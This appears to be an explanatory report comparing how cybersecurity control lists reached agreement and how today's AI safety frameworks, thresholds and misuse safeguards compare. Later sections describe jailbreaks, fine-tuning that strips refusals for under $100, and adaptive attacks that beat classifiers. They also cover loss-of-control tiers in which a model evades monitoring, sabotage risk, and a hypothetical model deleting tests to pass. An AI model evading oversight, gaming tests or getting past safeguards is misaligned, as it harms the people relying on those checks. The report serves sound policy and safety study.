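The trial covered one organisation and measured clicks, not losses, so it doesn't rule out every benefit of training. But it does make the insurance ratio of 1.76 look suspicious. Firms that run phishing exercises probably do other things that protect them better.

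### The end of forced password changes

Regular password changes were standard advice by the mid-1980s. Two American guides to passwords, the Department of Defense's *Password Management Guideline* (1985) and the National Bureau of Standards' *Password Usage* (1985), came out within seven weeks of each other. The advice made some sense when guessing a password could take a computer months. A change would also lock out an intruder who had stolen the old password without anyone noticing.

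Organisations turned this advice into strict rules. A US defence rule reproduced by STIG Viewer required users to change their password at least every 90 days and banned reuse of their last ten. It also required at least seven days between changes, probably to stop people from changing their password repeatedly until they could reuse a favourite, as at least one user elsewhere did.

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) seem to have been the first to measure whether required password changes kept intruders out. For *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, they obtained the password histories of more than 7,700 closed accounts at their university. They suspected that people made small, predictable edits, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2", so they wrote a program that started from a person's old password and tried the most likely edits first.

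If attackers could test guesses freely on their own computer, the program found the new password for 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. If they had to guess at the real login page, they could still get into 17% of accounts, with fewer than five guesses on average. Zhang and colleagues could study only the stored passwords they had cracked, so their sample may contain too many weak ones. Changing the password would also still have kept this program out of the other accounts. But earlier researchers had reported that frequent changes led people to write passwords down or choose very simple ones.

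Zhang and colleagues thought their results called into question the whole practice of requiring frequent password changes. Six years later, *Revisiting Password Rules* (Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2016) included this requirement among the conventional rules that recent research had challenged.

NIST reversed its advice in 2017. Its new digital identity guidelines said organisations "should not" make people change their passwords regularly, but had to force a change if there was evidence that a password had been compromised. In the 2025 revision, NIST replaced "should not" with "shall not", which turned the recommendation into a requirement. The first measurement came about 25 years after the 1985 guides, and the ban came about 15 years after that.

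## So how long did agreement take, and how complete is it?

Counting from the Ware Report of 1970, it took 35 to 39 years to produce catalogs and short lists much like today's. A ranking of controls based on studies of real outcomes took 54 years, and specialists have hardly settled the ranking yet. The wait looks much shorter if the clock starts in 1995, roughly when companies began to do business over the internet:

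| Date | Event | Years from 1970 | Years from 1995 | Kind of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | British code of practice | 23 | 2 years too early | Content, among a group of British companies |
| 2005 | First SP 800-53 | 35 | 10 | Content; obligation for US agencies followed in 2006 |
| 2009 | US civil, defence and intelligence agencies start work on a single framework | 39 | 14 | Content and obligation, within one government |
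| 2009 | American short list of 20 controls | 39 | 14 | Content, including which controls come first |
| 2024 | Woods and Seymour's ranking by outcomes | 54 | 29 | A first step towards evidence |

Agreement was incomplete at each of these dates. Few British organisations had adopted the 1993 code by 1996, and only the top two places in the 2024 ranking look reliable. Controls became mandatory in 2004 for shops that take cards, in 2006 for US agencies and in 2014 for some British government suppliers. Many other companies were never required to adopt them.

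The starting point depends on what specialists were trying to agree on. Ware's task force had already named several basic controls for shared computers, so 1970 makes sense for those, although few outsiders could read the report until 1975. But today's lists also have to protect companies that are connected to everyone else. Schulze and Silomon describe how the web brought malicious websites and online fraud in the 1990s, along with new defences such as encrypted web traffic, which the browser maker Netscape introduced in 1994. Counting from the web's arrival, the catalogs and short lists took only 10 to 14 years, but that leaves out the quarter-century of earlier work they drew on, including a British code that was already two years old.

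The list of useful controls also kept growing, so specialists couldn't have agreed on today's list in 1980. Organisations began to plan for backups in the 1970s. The first Cisco router that could block chosen network addresses came out in 1985, and emergency response teams followed the Morris worm, a program that spread itself across the internet in 1988.

### The case that the lists agree

In 2017 the credit reporting agency Equifax revealed a breach that exposed personal data on 143 million people. It had failed to install an update that had been available for two months. Companies in trouble with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, over their security have often argued that nobody can know what the law means by "reasonable" security.

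*The Duty of Data Security* (McGeveran, 2019) calls such claims "balderdash". It compares 14 frameworks that require or encourage US companies to protect personal data. Seven come from laws and regulators, and seven from private sources such as payment-card contracts, insurers' questionnaires and the CIS Controls. Most call for a company to assess its risks, write a policy, put someone in charge, train the staff, test the result and then repeat the process. They also call for limiting access to data and encrypting it in risky places, such as on laptops. McGeveran concludes that security experts broadly agree on the core of the duty.

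Published mappings between the catalogs support this view. CIS, for example, matches its controls to other standards, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a shorter and more general guide than SP 800-53. But a match may mean only that two controls are related. The lists also borrow from each other. The Cybersecurity Framework refers readers to the ISO standards and the CIS Controls, and the CIS Controls refer back to it. McGeveran chose the 14 frameworks as typical examples, so they don't show how many unusual ones exist.

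A bigger weakness is that much of the agreement is about management. As McGeveran acknowledges, the frameworks have much more to say about how to run a security programme than about the technology. Where they do get technical, they differ in how much they demand. In 2018, for example, they treated multi-factor authentication in at least five ways:

| Source | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| New York's financial regulations | Companies must use it when people connect from outside, unless the security chief approves an equivalent |
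| California's attorney general | Companies "should" use it for critical systems and sensitive data |
| NIST's Cybersecurity Framework | Authentication in proportion to the risk |
| One insurer's application form | An answer on whether the company used it for remote access |
| FTC | Companies should consider it |

Nobody in the table thinks multi-factor authentication is a bad idea, but the consequences of not having it differed. A company without it would have broken New York's rule and might have paid more for insurance, but it could have told the FTC that it had considered using it.

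### How much is reasonable?

State laws are vaguer still. According to 2022 slides on the website of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), 21 states had general laws requiring businesses to protect data. Most of these laws require only "reasonable" measures, but those in Massachusetts, Nevada and New York are more specific.

*Defining “Reasonable” Cybersecurity* (Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis, 2023) compares laws that California, Ohio, Oregon and New York passed between 2018 and 2020. Only Ohio and New York included a "safe harbour", which limits a company's liability after a breach if it had good security. The four states also didn't agree on which frameworks to recommend, though they seemed to be converging on some combination of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the CIS Controls. Indiana proposed a safe harbour in 2020, but the effort failed.

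McGeveran doesn't think vague wording is a problem. Lawyers distinguish between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Standards leave room for judgement, and courts have long applied them to careless drivers and doctors. Standards also suit security, because a hospital and a hairdresser face different risks and attackers change their methods.

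A reply, *Response to McGeveran's The Duty of Data Security*, argues that the original paper's evidence supports the opposite conclusion. It argues that if what is reasonable depends so heavily on each company's circumstances, the standard is in practice subjective and "offers no clarity at all". That seems too strong, since no company could seriously defend leaving default passwords on its servers, one of the failings the FTC alleged against the hotel company Wyndham. The criticism is fairer in harder cases, such as how quickly a small firm must install an update.

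Courts could have resolved such cases over time, as they did for drivers, but they have rarely had the chance because most lawsuits over data breaches fail on procedural grounds or end in a settlement. McGeveran cites 163 court decisions from 1993 to 2017, compiled by the law professor Charlotte Tschider. Fewer than two dozen discussed the content of the duty in any depth, and most of those dealt either with a narrow credit law or with whether a duty existed at all. In *Locking Down “Reasonable” Cybersecurity Duty*, Tschider argues that even organisations that regularly analyse their risks may not know what a court will consider reasonable.

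Appeals courts haven't cleared this up. In 2015 one court had "little trouble rejecting" Wyndham's claim that it couldn't have known what the FTC expected. In 2018 another court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order contained "precious little" about how to achieve reasonable security. The courts were answering different questions, so their decisions don't directly contradict each other, but a company reading both would struggle to know how much detail about security requirements it is legally entitled to.

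The Center for Internet Security's *Reasonable Cybersecurity* also says that US requirements increasingly mention reasonable security without defining it exactly. The center offers a guide to fill the gap, but it has a stake in the answer because states that want to be more specific often turn to lists like its own. A law review article, *Revisiting Reasonable Cybersecurity*, calls the legal frameworks "muddled and incomplete" and says the costs of poor security don't always fall on the party most to blame.

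### Standards with blanks in them

Ohio's safe harbour relies heavily on NIST's documents. Choi, in *NIST’s Software Un-Standards*, thinks this is a mistake, because the documents don't set a standard that anyone could fail. He traces one item in the Cybersecurity Framework, which is to fix each newly discovered flaw or record it as an accepted risk. The item refers to three controls in SP 800-53, which require an organisation to monitor its systems, review its risks and repair flaws, but let it decide how often to review and how quickly to repair.

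Two companies can fill in these blanks very differently, as they can with AC-7's limit on wrong passwords. One might allow two days to fix a serious flaw, the limit in Australia's 2011 list, while another allows 90. An organisation that adopts NIST's framework may therefore have done little more than write down its existing practices.

Choi traces this flexibility to earlier failures. A 1965 law required NIST to develop uniform computing standards for the federal government. In the first decade it published only 27, mostly on simple matters such as magnetic tape and codes for counties. It later worked hard on standards for the programming language COBOL, but programmers moved on to newer languages such as C. It also tried to standardise how people write and test software, but left most decisions to each project. NIST has since withdrawn nearly all of these standards.

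Encryption was the exception. NIST held an open competition for a new encryption method and published the winner in 2001 as a standard, which was widely adopted. Choi thinks this worked because an encryption method does one narrow, mathematical job. Experts can compare the strength and speed of the candidates, and a laboratory can check whether a product uses the method correctly, but nobody can test an entire company's security that way.

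Choi is right that following NIST's framework doesn't prove that a company is secure, or even more secure than others. He also cites criticism of FISMA, the 2002 law behind SP 800-53, including a count in which federal security incidents rose by more than 1,120% between 2006 and 2014. That increase is weak evidence against the controls, for the same reasons that the State Department's rising number of attacks is.

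Choi's main argument also leaves room for agreement on content. Specialists can agree that every company should fix serious flaws promptly and still disagree about whether "promptly" means two days or 90. The blanks let them share a catalog without agreeing on the deadline, but the catalog then doesn't help a judge decide whether 90 days was too long.

### Too many rules

US companies may also have to answer to several regulators at once. *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, says that federal rules on security and privacy are mostly not uniform. Many of the laws cover only certain industries or kinds of data. Shackelford and colleagues add that companies with customers in several states must follow laws that are often confusing and sometimes conflict.

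Securities brokers, for example, face two sets of security requirements. The Securities and Exchange Commission, their federal regulator, requires them to have security policies but says little about what should be in them. FINRA, the industry body that licenses brokers, asks for more. McGeveran considers the two consistent, so a broker that satisfies FINRA probably satisfies the commission too, but it still has to deal with both.

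Such duplication shows that regulators haven't agreed on obligation, though they may agree on content, since their requirements overlap only if they want much the same thing. Conflicting rules are worse, because a company can't satisfy both by doing more. The US national cybersecurity strategy includes plans to harmonise reporting requirements across federal agencies, which would reduce paperwork without changing the controls.

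### Known by 1970, still missing

Schulze and Silomon point out that the Ware Report already recommended:

- checking the identity of each user;
- keeping users and programs apart;
- giving users permission to read or change only certain files;
- logging every transaction;
- deleting data securely.

All five would fit in a catalog today, but organisations don't always apply them. The 2023 review by US security agencies showed this for administrator rights.

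Updates are a newer idea, but the pattern is similar. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. According to Shackelford and colleagues, it hit about 230,000 computers that nobody had updated and cost an estimated $4 billion. Equifax revealed its breach four months later. California's attorney general studied 657 breaches and judged in hindsight that the CIS Controls could have prevented or limited many of them.

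Schulze and Silomon think complexity has replaced ignorance as the main problem, though they also blame complacent users. Each decade brought new technology before organisations had finished securing the old, so many now run several generations of equipment at once. Some of it is so old that its maker no longer supports it, and few employees know how it works. Organisations also find it easier to buy another security product than to change how people work.

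Lack of concern doesn't seem to explain the gap either. Shackelford and colleagues surveyed organisations in Indiana, and 95% of those that answered were somewhat or very concerned about a cyber incident, which they rated as considerably more likely than a fire. But only 197 of more than 3,000 organisations completed the survey, and those that cared about security were probably more willing to do so.

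Financial incentives are a more convincing explanation. A company that skimps on security doesn't bear the full cost of a breach, because some of the damage falls on its customers and business partners. The public doesn't reliably punish it either. Shackelford and colleagues cite a study of 43 companies in which the largest breaches tended to hurt a company's reputation, but people viewed the brand more favourably after an average-sized breach. They suggest that the news coverage may have made the company better known.

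## How far do today's lists of AI controls agree?

Today's lists of AI controls cover much the same topics. Most include testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting their weights from theft. But the lists seldom agree on how dangerous a model has to be before a safeguard applies, or on how to measure the danger. They also agree less about alignment than about misuse.

### NIST's overlays for AI

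NIST is adapting SP 800-53 to AI by writing overlays for it. NIST (2025) released a concept paper in August 2025, and NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the five situations that the overlays will cover:

- an organisation uses generative AI, such as a chatbot;
- it uses predictive AI, for example to screen job applications;
- it uses an AI agent, which carries out tasks with little human supervision;
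- it uses several agents that work together;
- a developer builds AI models.

In January 2026 NIST (2026) published an outline of the overlay for predictive AI. NIST builds the overlay in three steps:

1. Match known attacks on AI systems to controls in SP 800-53.
2. Mark the controls that an organisation should already have because they are in the moderate baseline.
3. Adapt the controls to the way the organisation uses AI.

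Some of the changes are small. For example, AC-6, the control on least privilege, already limits what users and programs can access. The outline applies it to "users, services, models, and pipelines", so a model that screens job applicants might be allowed to read their CVs but not payroll records. The outline proposes 59 controls and enhancements, all from the existing catalog, though NIST also asked reviewers whether it should add new ones.

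Borrowing from the catalog should make agreement easier, because security staff already know the controls. But it also means the overlays mostly protect the AI system itself and would do much less about misuse by paying customers. The overlay for developers may do more about misuse, since NIST plans to draw on its draft guide to managing it.

The project is running late. NIST originally hoped to publish a first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST promised one by the third quarter, which ended in June 2026, and said it would finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. At the start of December 2026, the project's page still listed no draft overlay. NIST took a little over two years to get from FISMA to the first SP 800-53, so finishing in 2027 wouldn't be slow by its standards.

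An executive order of September 29, 2026 required US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and the project's page is now called NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026). The project's outline relies on the 2025 edition of NIST's list of attacks on AI, but in November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that concentrates on attacks against AI agents.

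NIST has a second, more general project, the Cyber AI Profile (now called the *Cyber SI Profile*), which applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The preliminary draft, which NIST (2025) released in December 2025, covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST planned to publish a fuller draft in 2026. In mid-November, NIST said on the project's page that it was still reviewing comments.

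### Twelve frameworks, nine elements

AI developers have done most of the work on misuse and alignment. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it applies if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had proposed the idea earlier that year. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) looked for nine elements in the frameworks of 12 companies. All 12 frameworks included safeguards for released models, some kind of oversight, and a process for updating the policy. Eleven included protections for model weights, and nine set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Only eight companies said when they would halt development, and seven promised to test models in a way that brings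 out their full abilities.

METR checked 12 frameworks for nine elements and found 89 of 108 possible matches, or 82%. Six frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, had all nine elements, so by this measure they overlap completely. The framework from Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, had four elements, all of which are in OpenAI's framework but make up only 44% of the nine found there.

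These percentages make the frameworks look more alike than they are, because METR's elements are about as broad as chapter headings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that frameworks differ in how often developers test their models and how much safety margin they leave below a threshold. Some include deleting a model's weights as a possible response to danger, while others go no further than pausing development.

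The companies also didn't reach their policies independently. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, says that 11 other companies adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and that these frameworks then served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU. The British code of practice spread similarly, from a group of companies to an international standard.

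METR's count is also a year old, and frameworks change quickly. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised it three times by the end of May. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed in July. The April revision said the company remained free to pause development even when the policy didn't require it. This is weaker than the promise to stop that METR had found in the earlier version. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but this doesn't help anyone who was relying on the promise.

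### From company policy to law

The EU's AI Act places duties on the developers of powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from 2025 describes how to meet them. Developers that sign the code must define risk tiers for each serious danger. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can already do, but each developer decides where one tier ends and the next begins.

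California's SB 53, a law passed in 2025, also lets developers set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they set those thresholds, and must follow it. A developer could therefore comply with a threshold that its competitors consider far too high. SP 800-53 has the same weakness where it leaves blanks for organisations to fill in.

The EU has separate duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Harmonised standards are supposed to give the details, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the matching part of the law. European standards bodies have been slow to finish these standards. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

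An international standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, has existed since 2023. Like ISO/IEC 27001, it leaves each organisation to judge its own risks, so a certificate doesn't show that a developer has tested its model for any particular dangerous ability.

Some developers now have to satisfy several of these lists at once. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with the new laws (OpenAI, 2026). The framework serves as the document that SB 53 requires and as a public summary of the one the EU code requires. It also cites ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's guide to AI risk as influences.

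### Four documents and eight measures

The table below compares OpenAI's new framework with the EU code, SB 53 and NIST's outline for predictive AI. "Explain" means the developer must publish its own approach to the measure and follow it.

| Measure | NIST outline | EU code | SB 53 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds or tiers of danger | Absent | Required | Explain | Required |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Absent | Required | Explain | Required |
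| Protection of model weights | Recommended | Required | Explain | Required |
| Monitoring for misuse after release | Absent | Required | Absent | Required |
| Reporting incidents to authorities | Absent | Required | Required | Required |
| Testing or review by outsiders | Absent | Required, with exceptions | Explain | Recommended |
| Holding back a model that is too risky | Absent | Required | Explain | Required |
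| Assessing the risk of losing control of a model | Absent | Required | Explain | Required |

SB 53 mentions seven of the EU code's eight measures, or 88%. If we count only measures that both documents require outright, the overlap falls to one of the eight, or 13%. Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, SB 53 requires developers to explain how they identify serious incidents, which a generous reader might count as monitoring for misuse, the one missing measure. That would raise the first figure to 100% and leave the second unchanged.

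OpenAI's framework includes all eight of the EU code's measures by name and fully matches seven. OpenAI wrote it partly to comply with the code, so the match shows that the company has accepted an obligation, but not that it would have chosen the same measures without one.

NIST's outline covers only one of the eight measures, but the comparison is unfair because the measures come from lists about dangerous models. If the table were built from NIST's 59 proposed controls instead, the other documents would cover few of them. NIST also assumes that an organisation already has the moderate baseline, which covers reporting security incidents, so it didn't need to list that again. NIST does propose monitoring, but to catch people attacking the system, whereas OpenAI also uses it to catch customers misusing the model.

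Incident reporting is the only measure that both laws require outright, but organisations are still working out how to handle AI incidents. In October 2026, the NSA joined NIST and other agencies in publishing advice on preparing for them (NSA, 2026). NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the report of a meeting with more than 400 participants, says NIST still needs to update its guidelines on responding to incidents. It also says that the division of responsibility between a model's developer, the companies that deploy it and its users needs to be clarified. If a hospital's AI assistant leaks patients' records, for example, the hospital might reasonably expect the developer to report the leak, while the developer expects the hospital to.

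### Thresholds that can't be compared

A threshold decides when the other safeguards apply, so disagreement here matters more than a missing element elsewhere. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put the rules of three leading developers on cyberattacks side by side:

| Developer | What triggers stronger safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (February 2026) | No cyber threshold |
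| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| OpenAI, "High" level (April 2025) | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, "Critical" level (April 2025) | Without human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |

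Anthropic's earlier policy named cyberattacks as a possible danger but said the right threshold wasn't clear yet. The February rewrite dropped the category. The company still tests its models for hacking ability, but its policy doesn't make any safeguard depend on the results.

OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the harm that would follow. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching DeepMind's threshold, for instance if it could automate attacks that defenders would quickly stop. Anterola and colleagues think these two levels are close enough to harmonise. OpenAI's "Critical" level has no equivalent at either of the other companies.

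This difference soon mattered in practice. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company couldn't rule out "Critical" abilities in Astra, a model it was about to release. OpenAI's rules require safeguards at that level even while a model is in development, whereas the same test results might not have triggered any requirements at another company.

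The developers also use different points of comparison. Suppose a novice can complete two of the ten steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure with the tools of 2021, six with today's free AI models, and seven with a new model. The new model adds five steps compared with the 2021 tools but only one compared with the free models. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons compares a model with the tools of 2021, and DeepMind's compares it with a world without generative AI, so both would count about five added steps. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, and could reasonably answer that a model one step ahead of the free ones would not.

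Meta defends this approach in its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), as a way to avoid overstating the risk from a capability alone. This is reasonable, because an ability that criminals can already get elsewhere adds little danger. But if every company compares its new model with its rivals' models, the models can become far more dangerous in small steps without any company ever crossing its own threshold.

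Several lists set a similar threshold for catastrophic harm. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's new framework uses nearly the same figures. Developers therefore have a common idea of the harm they want to avoid, but no common test of whether a model could cause it. Companies often rely on their own private tests, so outsiders can't easily check the results.

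### Could one formula fit them all?

Anterola and colleagues want to translate the thresholds into a common unit, expected harm per year:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks of one kind each year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If an AI model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 12%, the expected harm rises to $180 million, so the model adds $80 million. To account for who can use the model, Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm with AI by a factor that is below 1 when the developer restricts access and can exceed 1 when anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards.

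This is very similar to the US government's 1979 method for computer risk, and it is limited by the same lack of data. Anterola and colleagues say their values for attack volumes and success rates are illustrative. They use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for the total cost of cybercrime, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. By comparison, losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

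The formula is still useful for showing where two companies disagree. If one expects a model to double the number of attacks and the other expects little change, they at least know what data to look for. But the guesses behind the formula are too rough to support a precise legal limit.

Anterola and colleagues had more success with models that automate AI research. They propose measuring the usual pace of AI progress and checking whether a new model breaks the trend, instead of estimating harm. They think this would cover the thresholds of all three companies. But even these thresholds can be ambiguous. In February Anthropic's policy described a model that could "compress two years" of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the progress of AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers, and twice as much research doesn't necessarily produce twice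 as much progress. Anthropic chose the first meaning in its April revision.

AI developers may agree on how to measure a risk before they agree on how much of it to accept. In late November 2026, NIST asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on how to measure uplift, or what an AI model adds to a person's abilities. If developers all used one method, outsiders could compare their results, but the developers would still have to decide how much uplift is too much. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that the field had no clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk or linking a model's capabilities to it.

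### Less agreement on alignment

Of the 12 frameworks METR compared, 11 cover biological or chemical weapons and 11 cover cyberattacks. Only three, from Google DeepMind, xAI and the South Korean company Naver, list misalignment or loss of control as a separate danger. Several others cover related abilities, such as a model's ability to automate AI research or copy itself to other servers.

The gap has narrowed since then. OpenAI's main framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. Its new framework adds loss of control and harmful manipulation, both of which the EU code makes developers assess. OpenAI calls its tiers for loss of control largely "exploratory" and hasn't set any for manipulation, so the law probably prompted these additions more than any new discovery did.

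In the second of those tiers for loss of control, a model can do a human expert's work and reliably avoid detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. In the third, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading human control. A company would struggle to test for these tiers, because a model that can hide its actions might also hide how well it can hide them.

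Developers have started to accept that their tests may not show whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model hadn't crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage work, though its policy required one only for models over the threshold. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't show that the model was under it. The two companies have chosen similar precautions, but each still decides for itself when to apply them.

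Microsoft has drafted a different kind of list, a code of conduct that sets rules for how its models should behave (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, 2026). The models must put human control above finishing a task, accept being shut down, and fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft published the draft in September 2026 but hadn't used it in training. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

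OpenAI's framework also deals with shutdown, and counts a model that people can't reliably shut down as a loss of control. But Microsoft's rule describes how a model should behave, while OpenAI's tiers describe what it is able to do. A comparison that only marked "shutdown" as present in both documents would miss this difference. For example, if a programmer asked for a program that passes its tests and the model couldn't fix the program, a model that followed Microsoft's draft would report this instead of deleting the tests. OpenAI's tiers are meant to show whether a model that did delete them could hide it.

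## What evidence is there that misuse controls work?

The lists of AI controls overlap more on misuse than on alignment, and researchers have tested several of the listed misuse controls. When a model runs on its developer's own servers, the best defences can now take a skilled attacker many hours to break, though none has kept everyone out. When anyone can download the model, most of the defences disappear, and undoing the rest can cost less than $100. There is very little evidence on how much harm any of these controls has prevented.

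Developers rely mainly on five controls. Some of them stop working if the model is open-weight, which means that anyone can download its weights:

| Control | How it works | If the model is open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The developer removes dangerous material before training the model | Remains, but further training can reverse it |
| Refusal training | The model learns to decline harmful requests | Remains, but a little further training removes it |
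| Classifiers | Separate programs screen prompts and answers | Users can leave them out |
| Account checks and monitoring | The developer verifies customers and watches for suspicious use | Impossible |
| Restricted access | Only vetted customers get the strongest models | Impossible |

### Refusal training

A language model first learns from a huge amount of text, and its developer then trains it to behave as an assistant. This second stage includes refusal training, in which the developer gives the model harmful requests and rewards it for declining them.

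The model still retains what it learned from the text, so a user may be able to get it out with the right wording, known as a jailbreak. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning, or training the model a little more on new examples. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Deep Ignorance* that a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer, each a small adjustment of the weights, have consistently undone earlier attempts to make safeguards hard to remove.

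Safeguards can even disappear by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a more elaborate method that scrambles how a model processes dangerous topics, and found that it quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A hospital that fine-tuned an open-weight model on its own paperwork might therefore weaken a safeguard without noticing.

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same research, argues that suppressing knowledge in this way is plausible only when users must access the model through the developer's own service, where the developer can add other defences around it.

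### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate program that reads conversations and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic trains its classifiers on many examples that an AI model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The company can cover a new threat by editing the list and retraining. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which used two classifiers. One read the user's prompt, and the other read the model's answer as it appeared and could cut it off partway.

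Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) improved on this design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their classifier reads the answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless on its own. A very cheap check first reads signals from inside the model as it writes, and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier.

Anthropic offered outsiders bounties to attack each version. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most or all dangerous questions in a field. In this case there were eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table counts serious flaws, meaning attacks that answered more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give:

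| Version | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two stages, to save money | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The final version looks nearly four times as strong as the earlier design, but that estimate is based on a single flaw. If the two were equally strong, attackers would find about four flaws in 198,000 attempts on average, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by luck. There is better evidence that reading question and answer together helps. The three newer versions had a total of eight flaws in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, and luck is a much less likely explanation for that difference. Anthropic changed some of the questions and bounties between rounds, so the comparison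 isn't perfect.

A classifier also has to avoid refusing harmless requests. The first published version refused 0.38% of real traffic. Anthropic ran the final version on real conversations for a month from December 2025, and it refused 0.05%. The earlier design in the table had already reached 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the final version. The tests covered only weapons of mass destruction, so they don't show how well classifiers would work against fraud or hacking.

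Bounty hunters aren't the most capable attackers either. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Why old attacks make a defence look strong

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

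Testing a filter on old attacks overstates how well it works, because those attacks were designed to beat other defenses. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 jailbreaks that worked last year and builds a filter that blocks 990 of them, or 99%. A real attacker will abandon the methods the filter blocks and concentrate on the ones that get through, so the 99% is a poor guide to how often that attacker will succeed.

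Attackers can also improve their odds by trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. After 500 attempts, the chance is over 99%.

Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on recorded exchanges with attackers and in live rounds. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges, the best of their checks that take little compute let through about 1.4% of attacks. They left out anyone whose exchanges had been used to train the classifiers, which is fairer than testing a classifier on its training data. The live rounds are better evidence, because attackers in a recording can't change tactics when the check blocks them.

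A successful jailbreak doesn't always help the attacker much, because some methods make the model less capable. Two methods that beat the older classifiers lowered a model's score on a difficult science test from 74%, one to 32% and the other to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues worried about the gap between those two scores, since it suggests that attackers could find other methods that weaken the model less.

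The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. It published the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, after two years of testing. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), the time rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers still found a way past every system's safeguards. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that protection varied substantially between developers and between kinds of misuse.

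The time an attacker needs is a more useful measure than the share of attacks blocked, because it gives some idea of who would give up. The Air Force's 1972 panel used a similar measure when it estimated the time and cost of a break-in. A control that takes an expert several hours to break would stop most curious teenagers but probably not a determined group. If someone publishes a working jailbreak, the next person may need only a few minutes.

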